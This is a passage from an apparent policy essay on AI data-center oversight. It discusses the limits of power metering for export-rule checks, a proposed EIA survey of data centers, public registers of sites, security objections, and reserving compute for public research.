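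Neither method can identify the model, its training data or its purpose. A meter can't show whether a model is meant for medicine or cyberattacks, or whether the customer is a hospital or a front company. Reinforcement learning may also look partly like inference, because the model spends much of the run writing answers. Using a very small share of a site can be enough to break a rule. The export rule of November 2026 has a threshold of about 760 H100s, which draw about 1 MW, or 0.1 percent of a gigawatt campus's power.

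### What better information would cost

In November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 replies at a total cost of $1.16 million, or about $830 per reply, which is the cost of renting a megawatt of AI chips for 40 minutes.

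The survey could cover off-grid sites because it goes to data centers instead of utilities. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its trial surveys would include questions about behind-the-meter generation and that it was working toward a mandatory national survey. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies for the first voluntary trials, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. But the November notice does not specify whether replies will be mandatory, and EIA would publish only totals, which would help grid planners but not neighbors who want information about a particular plant.

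Disclosing confidential information would hurt the companies more than the paperwork would, and they may go to court to avoid it. In early 2024, EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners. An industry group sued, partly because EIA had requested proprietary data, and Utility Dive reports that EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy what it had collected. EIA is now using a slower process, which should be harder to challenge.

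A public register would go further by listing each site's owner, capacity and generators. FERC has approved a register of PJM customers of 50 MW or more, but utilities supply the entries, so off-grid sites would be missing. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1, 2026 that would add computing sites to EIA's Form 861. That form has a similar gap because it mainly collects data from utilities. States could fill this gap cheaply by putting the air permits they already issue into one searchable public list.

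Companies object that a register would help competitors, and since Iran published a map of Stargate UAE, they can also argue that it would help attackers. The security argument is fairly weak for a site that anyone can find in commercial satellite images, but stronger for floor plans, substation details and the names of military customers, which a register could leave out.

Reserving part of each site for public use could provide access. At the price Microsoft pays Nebius, 1 percent of a 1 GW site, or 10 MW, would rent for $116 million a year. With the chips Epoch expects at Stargate UAE, that capacity would give about 5,000 research groups the equivalent of four H100s each. Either the government would have to pay the rent or the developer would have to give up the income, and a public body would have to decide who gets the chips.

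Host countries have the most bargaining power over such terms before they grant the land and electricity. A useful agreement would specify the share, the price and who allocates it, and would bind the next tenant as well as the first. It could also require a meter that inspectors can read. A developer might threaten to go elsewhere, but a year's delay costs a company $2.9 billion even if it can put off buying its chips, and $116 million a year is only 4 percent of that.
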